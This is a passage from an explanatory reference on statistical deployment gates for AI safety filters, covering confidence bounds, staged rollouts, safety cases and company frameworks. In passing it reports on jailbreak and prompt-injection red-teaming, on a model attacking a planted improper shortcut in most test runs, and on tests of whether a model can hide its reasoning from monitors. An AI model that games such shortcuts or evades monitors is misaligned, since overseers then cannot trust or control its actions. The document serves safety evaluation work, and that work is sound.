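| 70 of 20,000 benign prompts flagged | 0.35% | at most 0.43% | met |
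| 7 of 2,000 benign prompts flagged | 0.35% | at most 0.66% | inconclusive |

The two smaller tests didn't show that the filter is bad. The upper bound for 186 of 200 is 95.7%, which is above 90%, so the result is inconclusive. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026), a study of when to release a language model's output, uses a sealed rule of this kind, under which it calculates two one-sided 95% bounds and labels each claim supported, refuted or inconclusive.

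A developer can convert the limits into counts before the test, so that nobody has to do statistics afterwards. To pass, the filter has to catch at least 916 of 1,000 harmful prompts, or 188 of 200, and it may flag at most 83 of 20,000 benign prompts, or 4 of 2,000 (calculated for this reference). The observed rate has to be better in a smaller test because chance affects the result more.

Many gates compare the observed rate directly with the pass mark. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), for example, sets a safety pass rate of at least 95% for each new version of an application and describes this as near-zero tolerance for filter failures. With such a gate, a system whose true rate is exactly at the limit passes about half the time, however large the test. A filter that truly catches 88% of harmful prompts would catch at least 90% in 23% of tests with 200 prompts, but would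 catch the required 188 in only 0.4% of them (calculated for this reference).

### What an observed score can hide

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a test with a pass threshold and shows how uncertain many of its verdicts are. The test checks whether someone has removed a model's safety training, not whether a filter works. It measures how far apart the model's internal activations are for harmful and harmless prompts. A model passes if the separation is more than 3.5 standard deviations.

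Each score comes from only 16 pairs of prompts. Messenger resampled the pairs 1,000 times to get 95% intervals for 14 models on three measures. Of the 42 intervals, 26 included the pass line, so resampling could have changed the verdict. One model's score of 8.37 was above its own interval, which ran from 3.64 to 7.95. The tool picks the direction that best separates the sample it has, which inflates the score.

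Messenger recommends reporting the lower bound. On the main measure, eight models pass by their scores, but only two have a lower bound above 3.5. Two of the other six had altered safety training and complied with nearly all of 20 harmful prompts.

However, the lower bound excludes those two only because the test is small. One of them is an altered version of Google's Gemma 2, with an interval from 2.53 to 6.61. The original, which complied with 5% of the prompts, has almost the same interval, from 2.91 to 7.21. More prompt pairs would narrow both intervals, and both models might then pass. One of the two models that pass on the lower bound complied with 57% of the harmful prompts. A confidence bound protects against a lucky sample, but it can't correct a score that is only loosely related to harmful behaviour.

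### Requiring a filter to pass every test

The gate in the example has two requirements, each tested at the 5% level, and the filter must meet both. A filter that misses too many harmful prompts can pass the gate only if it passes the detection test by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time. Having to pass the false-positive test too can't raise that probability. The developer therefore doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, but would if passing any one of several tests were enough.

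Requiring a filter to pass every test increases the risk of rejecting a good one. If each test has 80% power, a good filter's chance of passing them all falls from 64% with two independent tests to 33% with five. For an 80% chance of passing all five, each test needs about 96% power, which takes roughly 82% more cases than 80% power does (calculated for this reference).

In the worked gate, suppose the filter's true rates are the observed ones, so it deserves to pass.

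| Test size | Passes on detection | Passes on false positives | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful and 20,000 benign prompts | 96% | 94% | 91% |
| 200 harmful and 2,000 benign prompts | 35% | 17% | 6% |

(All figures in this table are calculated for this reference.)

With the smaller test, the developer would almost always withhold or retest a filter that meets both requirements. That is a reason to enlarge the test. Loosening the limits would also raise the pass rate, but it would let worse filters through.

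Averaging the criteria into one score avoids the loss of power but lets a strength in one area hide a dangerous weakness in another. *InvisibleBench* (Madad, 2025) tested four models as companions for family caregivers. Safety, which mainly measures whether a model recognises a crisis, counts for 20% of the overall score. Three models scored above the 70% pass mark overall, although their safety scores were only 11.8%, 17.6% and 27.3%. The model with the highest safety score, 44.8%, had the lowest overall score.

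Madad's gate has a second rule to prevent this. A single serious failure, such as missing an explicit statement of suicidal intent, fails the model whatever its score. But each model faces only 17 scenarios, and even with no failures in 17 independent cases, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 16% (calculated for this reference). The gate also sends models that score between 50% and 70% without a serious failure to manual review, but a result outside that band can still be inconclusive. For example, a model that scores 72% on 17 scenarios passes, though it could easily have scored 68% on different ones.

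*AgentAssay* also requires the test to cover a minimum share of the system's behaviour before its gate deploys the system automatically. A filter's developer could similarly require a minimum number of prompts in each language and each category of harm.

### How much evidence the stakes call for

The 5% level is a convention that doesn't depend on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur uses two other quantities to derive how much evidence a clean test must provide. The *loss ratio*, L, is the loss from deploying an unsafe system divided by the loss from delaying a safe one. The *prior odds* are the odds, before the test, that the system is unsafe.

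Deploying is the better choice if its expected cost is no higher than that of waiting:

P(unsafe) × cost of unsafe deployment ≤ P(safe) × cost of needless delay.

Dividing both sides by P(safe) and by the cost of unsafe deployment gives

odds that the system is unsafe ≤ 1/L.

Because a test result multiplies the prior odds by its likelihood ratio, the developer should deploy only if

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds).

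If deploying an unsafe filter is 100 times as bad as a delay and the prior odds are even, the test has to cut the odds that the filter is unsafe by a factor of 100 to justify deployment. The next table gives the number of prompts the filter must handle without a failure to achieve this, if an unsafe filter fails on 1% or 0.1% of prompts and a safe one fails half as often.

| Loss ratio | Prior probability that the system is unsafe | Clean prompts if the unsafe rate is 1% | Clean prompts if the unsafe rate is 0.1% |
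|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 458 | 4,602 |
| 100 | 20% | 639 | 6,433 |
| 100 | 50% | 915 | 9,204 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 1,372 | 13,806 |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 2,743 | 27,611 |

(The second, fourth and fifth rows are calculated for this reference with Kaur's formula.)

The number of prompts needed rises slowly with the stakes. With an unsafe rate of 1%, a tenfold increase in the loss ratio adds about 457 clean prompts. If the harm is ten times rarer, the test needs ten times as many prompts.

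The formula also shows what the usual 5% standard assumes about how bad an unsafe deployment is compared with a delay. A test with no failures in 299 prompts rules out a 1% failure rate at 95% confidence, but it lowers the odds of a 1% rate versus a 0.5% rate by a factor of only about 4.5. Someone who started with even odds should still think there is an 18% chance that the rate is 1%. Deploying at that point makes sense only if an unsafe deployment is at most 4.5 times as bad as a delay (calculated for this reference). Few people would accept that ratio for a filter that guards against mass-casualty weapons.

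The largest numbers in the table are easy to misread because the calculation assumes that the test prompts represent real attacks. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the filter is unsafe in a way that none of the test prompts can reveal. The probability that it is unsafe then stays at about 2% or higher, however many test prompts it handles correctly, but deployment at a loss ratio of 100 requires a probability below 1%. When the stakes are high, a different kind of test soon becomes more useful to the developer than a larger one.

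### The case against significance as the criterion

Some health economists reject significance tests as a basis for decisions. *The irrelevance of inference* (Claxton, 1999) is the best-known statement of this view. Claxton argues that a health service that refuses a new treatment is choosing to continue with the old one. It should therefore choose whichever has the higher expected benefit after costs, even if the difference is not statistically significant. In his view, uncertainty matters for the separate decision of whether to pay for more research. The argument remains contentious, and a researcher's 2020 post about it, *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?*, calls the paper "notorious".

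The American Statistical Association takes a milder position in its statement on p-values, advising against basing policy or business decisions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. ACTA (2026), an alliance of Australian clinical trial groups, restated this advice in a set of slides.

Claxton's argument applies well to the choice between two filters. When Cunningham and colleagues compared their whole-exchange classifier with the older pair of classifiers, the difference in high-risk vulnerabilities was not significant (p = 0.25). A developer who required significance would keep the older system. But the newer one had about half as many vulnerabilities per query and refused less production traffic (0.038% compared with 0.073%), though it needed 50% more computing power. If the developer can supply that, the newer classifier is the better choice because its expected results are better.

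Developers can calculate the value of further testing in the same way. Suppose an unsafe release does 100 units of harm, a needless delay does one unit, and the probability that the system is unsafe is 5% based on earlier evidence. The expected harm is 5 units if the developer releases the system now and 0.95 units if the developer withholds it. The developer should therefore withhold it, even though it is probably safe.

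Suppose the developer could test 500 more prompts before deciding, and that an unsafe system fails on 1% of them and a safe one on 0.1%. The best rule is to release the system only if it fails at most once. An unsafe system would pass 4% of the time and a safe one 91% of the time, so the expected cost falls to 0.28 units. The test is worth running if it costs less than this reduction of 0.67 units, which is about two-thirds of the cost of a needless delay (calculated for this reference).

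Health services have used such methods. *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions*, a case study from York, where Claxton works, describes commissioned work by York researchers on using them to prioritise US studies that compare treatments. York wrote it for REF, the UK's national assessment of university research. A later York case study for REF extends the analysis to approvals that a health service might withdraw once further research has results. *Uncertainty, Evidence and Irrecoverable Costs* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2011) also considers costs that can't be recovered if a decision is later reversed.

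Releasing an AI model can also be hard to reverse. A company can withdraw a model that it serves from its own computers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded or undo harm that someone has already caused with the model. Testing before release is more valuable when the developer can reverse less afterwards.

### Why fixed error rates restrain interested parties

A decision analysis needs a prior, a loss ratio and a value for every outcome. A developer who wants to release a model can choose numbers that favour doing so, and outsiders would struggle to prove them wrong. If the developer lowers the loss ratio from 100 to 10 in the example above, the expected loss from releasing the system falls from 5 units to 0.5, and release becomes the better choice without any new evidence about the filter. A fixed error rate leaves out some relevant factors, but it is harder to adjust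 to get the decision the developer wants.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) analyses this conflict as a game between a regulator and a company. The company has private information about its product's quality and decides whether to pay for a trial. The regulator sees only the trial data and has to set a rule that works even though the company pursues its own profit.

A 5% error rate may not deter a company from seeking approval for a worthless product. Suppose a trial costs $1 million and approval is worth $100 million. A worthless product has a 5% chance of approval, so the company's expected income from the trial is $5 million, five times the cost. The regulator would have to lower the error rate to 1% to remove the expected profit (calculated for this reference). Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, study how a regulator should choose a p-value threshold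 when it expects companies to respond to these incentives. The threshold affects which companies apply as well as which applicants pass. They checked their model against public data on drug approvals.

These models don't transfer directly to safety filters, because the developer usually writes the rule, runs the test and makes the decision. But a similar conflict can exist inside a company, between the team that built a filter and the people responsible for its safety. It also exists between the company and the public.

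The two approaches are compatible if the developer uses them at different times. Before the test, the developer can use the likely consequences of its decision to choose the limits, the error rates, the sample size and the default after an inconclusive result. Once testing starts, those choices stay fixed, as in Mahato's frozen rule for biology filters. Outsiders can then argue about the assumed consequences without suspecting that the developer chose them to fit the data.

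### Releasing in stages

A developer can choose a partial release. In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) analyse rules that widen a product's approval as evidence accumulates. They look for rules under which a company with an ineffective product can't expect to profit, no matter when it stops testing.

Their rules measure evidence with an *e-process*, a running score whose average is at most 1 for an ineffective product, no matter when the company stops testing. Such a product's score has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching 10 and at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. Suppose testing costs $1 million. The regulator could allow a limited release worth $5 million when the score reaches 10, and a wider one worth a further $50 million when it reaches 100. An ineffective product would then earn at most $5 million/10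 + $50 million/100 = $1 million on average, which only covers the cost of testing.

The likelihood ratio in Wald's sequential test is a score of this kind. If a 1% failure rate is unacceptable and 0.1% is good, a filter with no failures reaches a score of 10 after 255 cases and 100 after 509. If the release were worth $1 billion, the filter would need a score of 1,000, which takes 764 cases without a failure (example figures calculated for this reference).

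In the version with gradual rewards, the company keeps what it has earned even if later evidence is bad. This works better for payments than for releasing a dangerous model, because the developer must be able to reverse each stage of a release. The rules also limit the profit a company can expect from a bad product, but they don't limit the harm the product does.

The natural first stage for a filter is shadow deployment, which measures the burden it would place on real users without affecting them. In the month-long shadow deployment by Cunningham and colleagues, the filter flagged 0.05% of queries. Even if every flag was a mistake, the false-positive rate was about 0.05%, a tenth of the limit in the worked gate, so this comparison doesn't require labelling the flags. The rate could still be much higher among chemists or nurses.

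Shadow deployment requires traffic, so it is most useful for adding or replacing a filter on a running service. For an unreleased model, the developer can run the filter on conversations with an earlier model, but the new model may answer differently. Williams and colleagues' method could partly solve this by having the new model write fresh answers within old conversations. Shadow deployment also can't show how people respond to being blocked. A legitimate user might rephrase the question and get an answer, and an attacker might start looking for a way around the filter.

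The next stage is a limited rollout, in which the filter acts on a small share of traffic, or the protected model is available to a small group. The developer needs stopping limits that allow for repeated checks. Suppose the limit on false positives is 0.5%, and the developer wants to notice quickly if the rate is 1%. The developer can keep a running score that starts at 1, doubles whenever the filter wrongly blocks a legitimate request, and shrinks by about 0.5% whenever it correctly lets one through. The developer pauses the rollout if the score reaches 20. If the true rate is 0.5% or lower, the chance of a pause is at most 5%, however often the developer checks. If the rate is 1%, the developer pauses after about 1,700 legitimate requests on average (calculated for this reference). The calculation assumes that requests are independent, so a developer should avoid counting one user's repeated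 attempts as separate cases.

A count is less suitable as a stopping limit for severe harm, because one confirmed case of a user obtaining detailed weapons instructions can be reason enough to pause. But a rollout in which no such case is found is weak evidence of safety. If 1% of users have access, most attackers may not be among them, and those who are may need weeks to find a weakness. Restricting access to vetted professionals reduces the danger further, but also excludes the people whose attacks the developer most needs to observe.

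### What production data cannot show about misses

Reviewers can read the requests a filter flags and estimate how many of the flags are correct. The misses are among the requests it didn't flag, and there are far too many of those to read.

Suppose a filter flags 500 of a million requests, and reviewers find that 90 of those are harmful. They then read a random 10,000 of the remaining 999,500 and find nothing harmful. The 95% upper bound on the share of harmful requests in the remainder is 0.03%, or about 300 requests. The filter may therefore have caught all the harmful requests or as few as 23% of them (90 of 390). To show that it caught at least 90%, the reviewers would have to read about 300,000 unflagged requests without finding a harmful one (calculated for this reference).

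Reading the requests that scored just below the threshold is a more efficient way to find misses, since they are probably more common there. It won't reveal an attack that makes a harmful request look completely innocent, because such a request scores far below it.

A second filter can help estimate how many harmful requests the first one misses. Suppose the first filter catches 90 harmful requests and the second catches 80, including 76 that the first also caught. This suggests that the first filter catches 76 out of 80, or 95%, of harmful requests, so there were about 95 in total and it missed about five. This works only if the filters' errors are independent. If both miss the same kinds of attack, as two similar language-model classifiers tend to, the estimate is too low, and an attack that gets past both doesn't affect it at all.

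Changes in the flag rate are ambiguous too. If flags fall by half after a filter goes live, attackers may have given up, or they may have found a method the filter doesn't detect. The developer can tell these apart by regularly sending known and newly written attacks through the live system. These tests only cover attacks the developer has thought of, so they work best alongside continuing red-team campaigns.

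### Retesting after a change

A test result applies to the system the developer tested. A new threshold, a new version of the protected model, longer conversations or access to web search can change the error rates. The first check in Cunningham and colleagues' final system reads the internal activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it can't simply be moved to another model. Even a filter that reads only text may receive different answers to check when the protected model changes.

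Some small changes to a filter don't need the full deployment test. A developer can first run the old and new versions on the same stored prompts. If both versions make the same decision on every prompt, the change probably had little effect on cases of that kind. If any decisions differ, or if the change exposes the filter to new kinds of input, the developer needs to test the new version on fresh prompts and apply the original limits.

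Testers should add any attack that gets past the filter to the stored set, so that they notice if a later version fails on it. Once the developer has repaired the filter with that attack in mind, the filter's result on it is no longer evidence about unseen attacks. To learn whether the repair stops other attacks of the same kind, testers have to try new ones.

Frequent updates also give bad versions more chances to pass, just as repeated tests of a single filter do. A developer who updates a filter every month therefore needs a lower error rate for each test, or a way to withdraw a version quickly if later evidence suggests it is unsafe.

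## What developers and public bodies require and report

A deployment gate needs a numerical limit, a sample size, a confidence level and a record that the developer fixed all three before the test. Official UK guidance sets out the order of the work but leaves developers to define their own requirements. Company policies mostly state their aims in words rather than numbers, and reports on individual models give only some of the figures needed to check a deployment decision.

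### The UK's five steps

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) came out of the institute's own tests of AI companies' safeguards and its discussions with developers. It recommends five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve. If the company forbids users to carry out cyberattacks with the model, the requirement is that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. The developer also names the attackers it has in mind and its assumptions.
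2. List the safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful output, some keep dangerous people from using the system at all, and some keep the others effective as attacks change.
3. Document the evidence that they work, such as red-team campaigns, tests on fixed prompt sets and automated attacks. Outside organisations should gather some of this evidence or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can defeat a filter that was strong at release.
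5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why. The institute sees value in showing this justification to outside reviewers and publishing it, with redactions if necessary.

*Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* makes recommendations that the institute can only encourage companies to follow. The institute's summary of the paper gives no sample size, confidence level or pass mark. The full paper comes with a template of questions for developers to answer.

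The first step matters most to a statistician. No filter stops every attack, so a requirement to "prevent" cyberattacks can't be tested until the developer turns it into a limit, such as a maximum share of campaigns that succeed. Setting the limit in the first step rather than the fifth also keeps the developer from choosing one that fits the results.

### From red-team effort to an estimate of risk

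*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could carry out the five steps with numbers. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Several of the researchers work at the AI Security Institute.

Their example is a hypothetical developer whose assistant, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice here has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer wants to show that, with safeguards, the assistant adds less than a fixed amount of expected harm, which it could measure in deaths or financial damage per year.

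The developer first measures how much work it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts on the threat write a set of requests that a novice would need answered. Members of a red team try to get answers, which the developer grades from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected assistant). This produces a curve for each member relating the number of requests fulfilled to the time spent evading the safeguards.

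Account bans would keep interrupting these tests, so the developer measures their effect separately. It tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account despite identity checks. The developer then combines the curves into a distribution for E(r), the total time needed to get r requests past the safeguards.

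The next step is an *uplift model*, which estimates how much harm the assistant adds. Experts estimate how many novices attempt the harm each year (a), the average damage of a successful attempt (D) and how long novices persist before giving up, described by a probability density f(t). If p(t) is the probability that an attempt of length t succeeds, the expected annual harm is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

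The developer calculates this once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the harm that the assistant adds. (The paper's formula for the world without the assistant contains the success curve for the unprotected assistant, apparently a misprint.)

Experts can estimate p(t) for the unprotected assistant from tests of its capabilities. To get the curve for the protected assistant, the model assumes that novices make the same progress but take longer. If a novice makes Q requests a week, r requests take r/Q weeks without safeguards and E(r) weeks more with them, so

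p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

For example, suppose ten novices a year each try for ten weeks. Each novice's chance of success grows by 0.05 percentage points a week without AI and 0.3 points a week with an unprotected assistant. If novices must spend two weeks evading safeguards for every week of useful work with the assistant, ten weeks of effort achieve as much as 3.3 weeks with the unprotected assistant.

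| Time spent on evasion for each week of useful work | Expected successes per year | Successes added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant available | 0.05 | |
| None (unprotected assistant) | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 1 week | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 2 weeks | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 4 weeks | 0.06 | 0.01 |

(All figures in this example are invented or calculated for this reference.)

If the developer allows at most 0.08 added successes a year, the safeguards are good enough when evasion takes two weeks but not when it takes one. A miss rate alone can't support this conclusion, because it doesn't show how long an attacker needs or whether the delay would make them give up. The AI Security Institute presents this link between safeguard measurements and a risk limit as the paper's main contribution. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, its summary of the paper, the institute argues that thresholds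 on measured safeguard performance would make release decisions more transparent.

### Reassessment after release

The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe follows three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. It keeps the red team working after release, with months to search for jailbreaks and money to buy those that criminals sell. If the estimate is on track to exceed the threshold, it improves the safeguards or restricts access within one month.

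The researchers simulated the worst case to check whether a developer that takes a month to react would be fast enough. A universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless, and risk rises quickly before leveling off at a higher rate. Risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so the developer would have time to react.

That conclusion depends on the kind of harm. If a novice with a universal jailbreak could cause a disaster within days, a month would be far too long, and the researchers leave such threats as an open problem. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't lead to more attempts. A widely publicised one probably would, leaving the developer less time.

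### Where the uncertainty enters

The uplift model has six assumptions:

- novices need at least two weeks of work to succeed
- the number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year
- attempts are independent of each other
- the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes
- safeguards don't change which requests novices make, or their order
- novices make a fixed number of requests a day and wouldn't benefit much from more

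Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions are false but think a developer can make all of them conservative. The fifth is especially doubtful, since a novice who is refused might well try a different plan.

Sampling error depends on the number of red-team members, because each member contributes one curve, however many queries they send. Suppose a developer has ten members whose evasion times vary by a factor of about 2.7 on either side of the median. The 95% interval for the median then runs from about half the estimate to twice the estimate. In the invented example, an estimate of two weeks would be compatible with a median of one to four weeks, and so with 0.01 to 0.10 added successes a year. That range includes the limit of 0.08, so the result would be inconclusive. With 40 members, the interval would narrow to a factor of about 1.4 on either side (calculated for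 this reference).

A bigger red team can't reduce the uncertainty in the other inputs. If 20 novices a year make an attempt instead of 10, the added risk doubles to 0.10 and exceeds the limit, even though the safeguards are as good as before. The example uses expert assessment as the evidence for several crucial claims, including that the requests are representative and that the estimates are conservative.

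The developer also has to show that red-team members are on average more competent than the novices they stand in for, and at least as well resourced. In the example, the developer does this by hiring people with a record of evading safeguards and paying them large sums for success. The example covers only novices, so the developer has to argue separately that the assistant can't raise the risk from skilled groups above the threshold.

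Clymer and colleagues call the model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but believe it is generally more useful than no model. They mainly recommend choosing cautious values, but warn that too much caution produces false alarms and burdens companies needlessly. Caution also compounds when a developer multiplies estimates together. Setting each of five estimates at twice its most likely value makes the calculated risk 32 times as high as the most likely values would.

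### What company frameworks promise

Many AI companies have published *safety frameworks*, policies that describe how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks, as they promised to do around a summit in Seoul in 2024. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They all did this work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management.

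Anthropic scored highest overall (34%) and Cohere lowest (8%), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so an unrealistic standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

Several of the criteria correspond closely to parts of a deployment gate.

| What the framework should contain | Highest score | Companies with that score |
|---|---|---|
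| A description in words of how well safeguards against misuse must work | 75% | OpenAI |
| A numerical threshold for those safeguards | no more than 10% | |
| Proof that the safeguards meet their thresholds | 25% | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Outside verification of that proof | 25% | G42, OpenAI |
| A commitment to halt development if safeguards fall short | 50% | Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI |

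On this scale, 25% means that a framework partly addresses the criterion but gives few details. Anthropic scored 25% on the criterion for proof that safeguards work because it committed to stress-testing them. OpenAI listed possible tests without committing to them, and Amazon and Microsoft promised to test their models again with the safeguards in place. A company could keep these promises with a test of any size.

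The lack of numerical thresholds is a more basic problem. The version of Anthropic's framework that Stelling and colleagues scored required that attackers with realistic resources be "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" seriously dangerous information. Two testers could see the same results and disagree about whether the safeguards met this standard. Companies can make such wording precise, as Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic did when they defined a high-risk vulnerability.

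Stelling and colleagues suggest a limit of 1% on the jailbreak success rate as an example of a measurable threshold. The developer would also have to specify the attacks, the number of attempts each attacker gets and the confidence level. At 95% confidence, and assuming independent attempts, the developer would need at least 299 attempts, all unsuccessful, to support a claim that the rate is below 1%. If the limit applied to whole red-team campaigns, the developer would need 299 unsuccessful campaigns, which is hardly feasible.

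The scores measure what companies promise in these documents, which may differ from what they do. For example, Anthropic's published red-team campaigns don't count because they aren't in its framework. A company can score well even if it sets a threshold that is too lenient and then ignores it. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. The scores predate the third version of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026.

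### Legal force

Stelling and colleagues explain that frameworks began as voluntary commitments but now have a legal role in two jurisdictions. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. These companies can show compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU AI Office a framework that meets certain risk-management criteria. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

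The Californian rule gives companies an incentive to keep their promises vague. A regulator can show that a company broke a promise to keep its jailbreak success rate below 1%, but would find it much harder to show that a company broke a promise of "appropriate" safeguards. A law that also required numerical limits would remove this incentive.

### What published test results leave out

Reports on individual models, usually called model cards or system cards, could make up for vague frameworks by giving complete results. Kaur did a preliminary review of nine of these reports, published by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 2023 and May 2025. Only one measure in all nine came with exact counts of both harmful results and cases. Kaur doesn't identify it, but it is probably the result of 4 in 328 prompts in the Claude 2 model card. None of the reports gave the information about correlated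 results that readers need to interpret the rates.

Readers can't tell how precise a reported harm rate is without the number of cases tested. If a company reports 0%, the 95% upper bound could be 26% (ten cases) or 0.03% (10,000 cases). A rounded rate of 1% could mean 1 harmful answer in 100, with a two-sided 95% interval of 0.03% to 5.4%, or 100 in 10,000, with an interval of 0.8% to 1.2% (calculated for this reference).

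Kaur proposes a template with 22 entries for each category of harm. The most basic are the unit of testing (a prompt or a whole campaign), the numbers of independent cases, failures and answers sampled per prompt, and an upper confidence bound. Others include a smallest detectable effect fixed in advance and the strongest claim the result supports. If a harm may be too rare for any feasible prompt set to detect, the company would say so and name the other evidence it relies on.

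Companies that run an evaluation already have the data for the basic entries in this template. Kaur's claim that they have the data for every entry is too optimistic. To report how often testers defeat a system known to be unsafe, for example, a company has to run extra campaigns. A company could publish the counts and bounds now and add the rest later.

A complete report also needs results from before and after the company adds its safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that companies often published only one of the two. OpenAI reported both for o1. Anthropic reported dangerous capabilities for versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused, but did not report how well the safeguards worked. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with its safeguards.

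The researchers showed why both knowledge and compliance matter by testing four models on chemistry. GPT-4o and o1 scored highest on a test of potentially dangerous knowledge, with 70% to 75% of answers correct. When the researchers rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with about 50% and o1 with fewer than 15%. The two models would have looked equally risky if the researchers had used only the knowledge test. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15% of the requests but scored only 45% on knowledge, so the compliance test alone would not have shown that o1 could do more damage if its safeguards failed.

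Readers can't tell how much of the protection comes from a filter unless they have the model's results both with and without it, as Mahato's biology studies showed.

### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is the first model the company has rated Critical for cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A model at this level, given the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Astra's release therefore depended heavily on safeguards.

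OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026), two days before Astra's release, that it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The document does not give the number of requests, a confidence interval or any refusal rate that Astra had to reach.

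The improvement is hard to doubt, because a few dozen requests per model would be enough to detect a difference that large. The rate itself is less certain. If OpenAI had required at least 90%, a result of 91.5% would be inconclusive with 200 requests (95% interval 86.8% to 94.6%) and a pass with 5,000 (90.7% to 92.2%; both intervals calculated for this reference). OpenAI attributes the figure to training the model, so it isn't a detection rate for the classifiers that protect the model.

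OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives more of the necessary information, including 95% intervals for tests on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Half of the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used in training. The company warns that these tests, too, ran without the model's production safeguards.

One test did include safeguards. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, used 1,810 recorded *prompt injections*, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads while it works. Within 15 attempts per scenario, attacks succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of the attacks probably share a scenario, so there are fewer than 1,810 independent cases, but the difference would be statistically significant even if they amounted to only 40 independent cases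 (calculated for this reference). OpenAI compares Astra's rate with the earlier model's, not with a limit that Astra had to meet.

In one test described in the card, OpenAI gave Astra very difficult hacking tasks and planted an improper shortcut. Astra never attacked the shortcut, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 55.4% of runs. OpenAI writes that this result doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit in real use, and it expanded its warnings about tests without failures six days after publication. But OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs in its discussion of the test, and readers need that number to calculate an upper bound on Astra's attack rate.

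The card is less careful about one image test. Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on hateful content, and OpenAI notes only that the decline "is not statistically significant". The lack of significance doesn't show that the decline was small, and the same is true of the rise in refusals under Anthropic's older classifiers.

OpenAI uses numerical thresholds based on the performance of human experts when deciding whether a model is dangerous enough to need strong biology safeguards. Astra exceeded the threshold on three of four tests, and OpenAI kept its High safeguards for biology in place. The table shows three of the four tests.

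| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in laboratory protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

The last column is deliberately cautious, because a model that refuses a question may know the answer. On the 60-question test, this treatment of refusals alone moves Astra from well below the threshold to above it. The protocol test result is inconclusive. Astra's score of 49 correct answers out of 108 is below the threshold, but the 95% interval (calculated for this reference) is 36% to 55%, which includes the threshold. This uncertainty made no difference here because OpenAI treated the model as High anyway.

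These thresholds show that a company can publish a number, explain where it came from and report a result against it. The same format would work for a filter's miss rate and false-positive rate.

The card also reports that an outside body, the AI Security Institute, tested whether Astra could hide its reasoning from monitors that read it. The institute had limited time and couldn't complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, so it made no claim about how well monitoring works overall. These details are more useful than a general statement that an outside body had tested the model.

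### Judgment and confidentiality

Companies have some good reasons not to commit to published numbers. Nobody knows which capabilities the next model will have, so a limit that seems sensible now may prove too strict or measure the wrong thing. Stelling and colleagues accept that phrases such as "may consider" can be a practical response to this uncertainty, but they point out that with such wording outsiders can't predict what a company will do or tell whether it kept its commitments.

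A company can keep some flexibility by publishing a date and a reason for each change to its limits, so that outsiders can check whether the change was justified. Stelling and colleagues note that a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 omitted. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. xAI may have had good technical reasons for the change, but outsiders had no way to check.

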